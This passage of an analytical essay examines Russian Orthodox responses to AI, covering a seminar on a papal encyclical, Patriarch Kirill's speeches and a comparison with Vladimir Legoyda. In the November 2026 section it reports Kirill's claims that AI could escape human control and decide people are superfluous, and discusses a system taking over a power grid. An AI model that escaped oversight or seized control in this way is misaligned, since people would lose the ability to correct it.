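The drafters can also measure their document against the Vatican's texts on AI. The Vatican published a note on artificial and human intelligence, *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025. Pope Leo XIV followed it with an encyclical, a formal teaching letter, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released it ten days later, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

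On 10 June about 50 people discussed the encyclical at the Moscow Patriarchate's postgraduate school in Moscow. They included philosophers from several secular universities, the deputy head of the Patriarchate's department for external relations, and Volkov, whom the programme listed as secretary of the AI working group. The moderator, Archpriest Vladimir Shmaliy, presented the encyclical's central claim that AI is a statistical model for processing data, without consciousness, emotions or moral freedom, and so cannot replace a person. That claim is consistent with Kliment's and Kipshidze's views.

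According to the school's summary, which Radonezh carried, the participants thought that the encyclical had no concrete mechanisms for regulating AI, was ambiguous about the limits of human nature, and risked making deductive reasoning absolute at the expense of spiritual experience. The summary does not attribute these criticisms to individual speakers, so it is unclear whether Volkov shares them.

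The criticism about mechanisms is hard to judge because the summary cites no passage of the encyclical and gives no example of a mechanism the participants found lacking. If the criticism meant that Rome had ignored regulation, it would be unfair to the Vatican's work as a whole. *Antiqua et Nova* called for spreading regulatory decisions across several levels of society, according to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on ecumenism.net. But that is a principle about who should regulate, not a mechanism.

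A pope may also have a reason to leave mechanisms out. A week before the encyclical appeared, the head of a papal academy said that profit-driven technology companies would "manipulate" and "bypass" a code of ethics, and that people's hearts had to change. The US Catholic bishops' conference published the remarks in *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026). The Russian drafters would also have to decide whether to include mechanisms, and Feoktist's stamp is the only one any of them has publicly suggested.

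The seminar concluded that the Russian Church needed its own document and set four requirements for it. The document should draw on what is distinctive in Orthodox teaching about the human being, avoid blindly copying Western models, include dialogue with technology companies and academics, and form the Church's position instead of reacting to outside challenges.

In October the Synod ordered the commission to work with science and business, which closely matches the third requirement, though nothing shows that the seminar influenced the decision. The demand for a distinctively Orthodox contribution will be harder to meet. The Russian drafters and the Pope already agree that a machine is not a person, and the summary does not explain what Orthodox teaching would add. The last requirement also seems inconsistent with the seminar itself, whose participants had gathered to respond to a papal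 encyclical sixteen days after it came out.

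## How do Patriarch Kirill's warnings compare with what Legoyda says?

In public, Patriarch Kirill treats AI as a much greater danger than Legoyda does. In 2025 Legoyda called AI a particular case for the Christian philosophy of technology. The same year Kirill told Russian legislators that AI was more dangerous than nuclear energy, and in November 2026 he said that the prophecies of the Apocalypse had never seemed so close to coming true. But they share many worries, and Kirill's emphasis has changed with his audience.

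### To the legislators, January 2025

Kirill gave his most specific warnings about AI in a speech on 30 January 2025 in the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament. Most of the speech, *Доклад Святейшего Патриарха Кирилла на XIII Рождественских Парламентских встречах* (Patriarch Kirill, 2025), was about families, abortion, migration and swearing, and he discussed AI near the end.

Kirill began with culture, saying that a program that learns from human work soon starts learning from its own output too. Experts thought, he said, that the human heritage might become buried in layers that many people could no longer reach or understand. His worry was about readers, while computer scientists have a related worry, called model collapse, that models trained on their own output will get worse. He also told the deputies that machines able to think and learn like a person might appear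 soon, and that such a machine would of course win a competition with an ordinary human mind.

Kirill then said that the Antichrist could gain power only in a society that supported him, and would not come down from heaven or up from the underworld. He said nobody yet knew what part AI might play in the Antichrist's rise to power. He added at once that this was no reason to reject science or AI, but that the state and society had to keep both under very strict control.

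A secular lawyer could defend his practical requests. He wanted the law to limit AI's part in preparing court judgments, so that a human court would still make decisions that affect a person's life. He also wanted legislation on deepfakes, which he said even forensic experts could not always recognise, and a system for checking whether what appears in the media is genuine. He did not say who would run that system, which matters because its operators would decide what the public may take as true.

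Kirill called AI more dangerous than nuclear energy, especially if people programmed it to harm morality and human society. A few minutes earlier, he had used nuclear energy as an example of a force that people had brought under control and put to peaceful use.

### To the teachers, January 2026

A year later, on 27 January 2026, Kirill spoke mainly to educators when he gave the main address at the Christmas Readings in the State Kremlin Palace. More than 5,000 people attended, including bishops, ministers, university rectors, school heads and Legoyda, according to Orthodoxia News Agency's *Святейший Патриарх Кирилл возглавил пленарное заседание XXXIV Международных Рождественских образовательных чтений* (2026).

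Kirill said that the uncontrolled spread of AI in schools could weaken natural intelligence, and gave the example of neural networks that offer to do children's homework or even sit their exams. He was convinced that no network could replace living contact between teacher and pupil. But he said there should be no dividing line between tradition and newer information technologies. The passages the agency quoted did not mention the end of the world.

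The participants endorsed Kirill's main points in a closing document, which Orthodoxia News Agency reproduces in *Итоговый документ XXХIV Международных Рождественских чтений «Просвещение и нравственность»* (2026). These points included the "obvious benefit" of digital exercise programs and the risk that careless use of neural networks would harm children's thinking. In response, the participants proposed strengthening the teacher's authority.

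The conclusions of the conference track on the Church's relations with the state, society and the media, one of twenty tracks, go further. According to them, AI must never replace human contact in social services or other sensitive fields that call for human qualities. It should remain a tool for technical tasks and have no part in decisions about a person's fate, and society should strictly control its development. The rule on decisions would cover Kirill's example of the courts, and probably decisions on benefits or the custody of children. It would be hard to apply to a hospital program that ranks patients by urgency, because the ranking is a technical task that may also determine who lives.

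The Holy Synod reviewed this document on 12 March 2026, which gives it more standing than an ordinary conference resolution. But reviewing a text does not make it the Church's position, and seven months later the Synod still thought a position had to be worked out.

On the bioethics track, Bishop Siluan signed an agreement with Andrei Neznamov, of the AI ethics code commission, and the mufti Albir Krganov. Rabbi Aaron Gurevich joined them remotely. They set up an advisory council on AI ethics to connect Russia's traditional religions with the national commission on the subject.

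### The argument of November 2026

Kirill spoke about AI twice more in one week that November. On 20 November the business newspaper Vedomosti reported his remark that one danger of AI is its ability to find and analyse the weak points of a mass audience to influence people. This danger, like that of deepfakes, comes from whoever is using the system.

Six days later Kirill spoke in Moscow's Cathedral of Christ the Saviour at the World Russian People's Council, a public forum that he heads. The audience included clergy, officials, members of parliament, scientists and teachers, and the theme was the unity of the people and "spiritual sovereignty". Early in the speech, which the newspaper Zavtra published, he spoke of sanctions and of enemies with a growing arsenal for influencing minds and feelings. He asked whether losing sovereignty had ever guaranteed a country's progress. He later asked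 a similar question about AI and the human race, doubting that development could do people any good if they lost the ability to decide for themselves.

Meduza's *Russian Orthodox Patriarch Kirill says God will task Christians with taming AI* (2026) sets out the rest of the argument, with a warning that the editors may have rephrased or reordered it. With the quotations in other media, it comes to this:

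1. AI is already stronger than people in many respects, and it could escape their control.
2. People still have two advantages, will and morality, and only there can they be stronger and keep AI under control.
3. A world of unlimited consumption and pleasure reduces both to nothing.
4. Only faith in God gives people a chance of preserving them.
5. God will therefore give Christians the mission of taming AI.
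6. Russia has a special part in this, because its people combine advanced science with deep faith.

Kirill gave some support for the first claim by saying that scientists who develop neural networks were sounding the alarm. According to Vesti, he thought they had serious reasons. This appeal to authority is reasonable, since the developers have some incentive to play down the danger. In 2026, little argument is needed to show that machines beat people at many tasks.

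In the published quotations, Kirill asserts the claim about will and morality without arguing for it, and it fits awkwardly with another part of the speech. He mentioned people who fear that AI, once it runs everything through an army of robots, may decide that human beings are a superfluous link in production. A system that could decide that would have something very like a will. Kirill could reply that pursuing a goal is different from choosing between good and evil and answering for the choice. That distinction is fair, but a machine with no conscience could still overpower people.

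The argument works better for a different danger, that people will give up control themselves. Kirill said that some already take AI's advice as objective truth. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, and does whatever it tells her, has given up control of the decision. She would need will and morality to disagree with the answer. They would help much less against a system that had taken over the power grid, where engineers and laws would matter more.

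Kirill also said, without evidence, that consumption reduces will and morality "to nothing". That is too strong, because many people who buy a lot still keep their promises and look after their parents. The best argument for his claim comes from Christian fasting, in which people strengthen the will by refusing things they want. An AI assistant that removes every small effort might weaken the will.

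The claim that only faith can preserve these qualities is the weakest. The most charitable reading is that a society needs some standard above efficiency, or it will eventually have no reason to refuse a machine that does everything better. Believers have such a standard, but so does an atheist who thinks every defendant deserves a human judge. A deputy could also support Kirill's own proposals to the Duma, such as a law on deepfakes, without believing in God.

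Even if faith were necessary, it would not follow that the mission belongs only to Christians. Muslims and Jews also believe in God, and their representatives had joined the agreement on AI ethics that January. The claim makes more sense as pastoral encouragement, since a mission gives frightened people something to do. In Meduza's summary, Kirill told Orthodox Christians not to despair.

He based his case for Russia's role on the country's technical knowledge and its faith. The most charitable reading is that a nation needs the skill to build AI and a reason to restrain it, and that Russia has both. But Kirill himself had given the Duma grounds to doubt Russia's faith. He told the deputies that many Russians did not really understand traditional values, and that people who professed them often approved of abortion and tolerated adultery. He said priests' experience and sociological research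 both supported this.

### What the headlines and the delegates made of it

Some reports made Kirill's speech sound more like a prediction than it was. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il wrote in its headline that AI was bringing the Apocalypse near. In the words it quoted, Kirill attributed the scenario in which people become superfluous to the fears of others, asked what would then await humanity, and said only that the prophecies seemed close. The radio station Govorit Moskva wrote that the Apocalypse would begin if Christians failed to tame AI, but that condition does not appear in its quotations from the speech. It also reported that he compared AI with nuclear weapons, while Kommersant and RT both reported a comparison with nuclear energy.

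The forum's delegates unanimously adopted a statement the same day, printed in Радонеж's *Соборное слово XXVIII Всемирного русского народного собора* (2026). In its paragraph on AI, they called the technology's evolution a challenge that was slipping out of control. They feared that people would lose themselves by trusting machines with decisions and personal choices. They also asked for an international system of measures to reduce the risks, but thought the measures each person takes in their own life would be decisive.

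This paragraph of the statement is more practical than the speech as the press reported it, and it does not make faith the only protection or give Russia a special mission in taming AI. But elsewhere in the statement the delegates described Russia as a "restraining force" against leaders who want to rule the world, a phrase that recalls the New Testament figure who holds back the Antichrist. The forum is not a governing body of the Church, so its unanimous vote is not binding.

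### A sovereign Russian AI

Kirill himself also calls for sovereign AI. In the Duma, he said that nearly all the major Western AI programs promoted political correctness and had become instruments of political manipulation. He said they were not neutral because they reproduced a particular set of values. He concluded that Russian AI should be as sovereign as the Russian state and Russian culture.

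Vladimir Putin has made a similar case. In remarks that Meduza added to its summary of Kirill's November speech, Putin said that models trained on foreign values could pass them on to millions of people without their noticing. He wanted Russia to monitor the safety, quality and behaviour of its own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. On this point the Patriarch's message suits the government well, though the resemblance does not show who influenced whom.

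The premise is reasonable, because developers choose what a model learns from and which answers to reward, and those choices favour some values over others. But this is also true of Russian developers, so a sovereign model would not be neutral either. Kirill did not say who should choose its values, or what would prevent the state from using it for the manipulation he complained about.

Sovereignty would not help with his other worries either. A twelve-year-old who has a Russian chatbot write an essay on Pushkin still hasn't thought about Pushkin, even if the essay is full of approved values. A specifically Orthodox or "spiritual" AI, which Kirill did not ask the Duma for, would have the same problem.

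### Kirill and Legoyda compared

On the five points where a comparison is possible, their public statements look like this:

| | Kirill | Legoyda |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the danger | More dangerous than nuclear energy, and the Apocalypse seems close | Not a global problem for the Church, though AI may be more than an instrument |
| Acceptable uses | Whatever serves people under human control, with special caution in courts | Educational videos and material for sermons, but nothing related to confession or the sacraments |
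| Children | Uncontrolled use in schools may weaken their intelligence | Limit use below a certain age, but study the effects and avoid alarmist bans |
| Remedy | Strict control by state and society, support for teachers, and above all faith | Responsible use, moderation, upbringing and education |
| Russia's role | A sovereign AI and a responsibility before the whole world | Not a theme of his remarks on AI |

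Much of this contrast could come from the two men's offices and the occasions on which they spoke. Kirill was giving keynote speeches and fitted his remedies to the audience, proposing laws to legislators, authority to teachers, and faith and sovereignty to a forum on spiritual sovereignty. Legoyda was mostly answering journalists, who asked about AI priests and digital sins. If anyone had asked Legoyda how parliament should regulate deepfakes, he might well have agreed with the Patriarch.

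Legoyda and Kirill have almost the same worries about ordinary users. Legoyda's joke about purgatory and Kirill's complaint about homework are both aimed at people who stop thinking for themselves. Kirill then connects his complaint to the Antichrist by asking what would become of a whole society of such people.

The track document from the Christmas Readings may also support this interpretation. It deals with relations with the state, society and the media, which are the responsibility of Legoyda's department. If his staff helped to write it, they called for strict control in a formal text while he was recommending moderation to reporters.

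But occasion does not explain everything, because Legoyda's deputy Kipshidze also answers journalists' questions and has spoken about AI much more harshly. Temperament evidently matters too. Legoyda was in the Kremlin hall when Kirill warned about schools. When TASS asked Legoyda about children four months later, he said he wanted to know whether thorough studies existed. The two positions are compatible, since Kirill said only that AI *could* weaken children's intelligence, but Legoyda was less ready to warn of harm before seeing the research.

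Legoyda and Kirill's main disagreement may be over whether AI is a technology like any other. Legoyda starts from the principle that tools are neutral, whereas Kirill told the Duma that the main Western models already have values built into them. In Kirill's view, a pupil who asks such a model an innocent question about the family could absorb those values without misusing it. Legoyda could answer that the developers misused the technology when they trained the model. That would be consistent with his principle, but it would shift the moral question from users to developers, about whom Legoyda has said much less.

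They may also disagree about the remedy. Kirill wants the state to control AI very strictly. Legoyda objected in 2021 to the state using digital technology to control people's lives, and he doubts that bans alone achieve much. These views conflict only if controlling AI means controlling the people who use it. A safety test for developers would satisfy both men, but the media checks Kirill proposed might trouble Legoyda if they became general censorship.

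In his November interview, which Kommersant reported three days after Kirill's speech on the Apocalypse, Legoyda neither repeated the Patriarch's warning nor softened it, so the interview does not settle whether he agrees. His silence is poor evidence that he does, because he may have given the interview before the speech, and a department head who answers to the Patriarch is unlikely to correct him in public.
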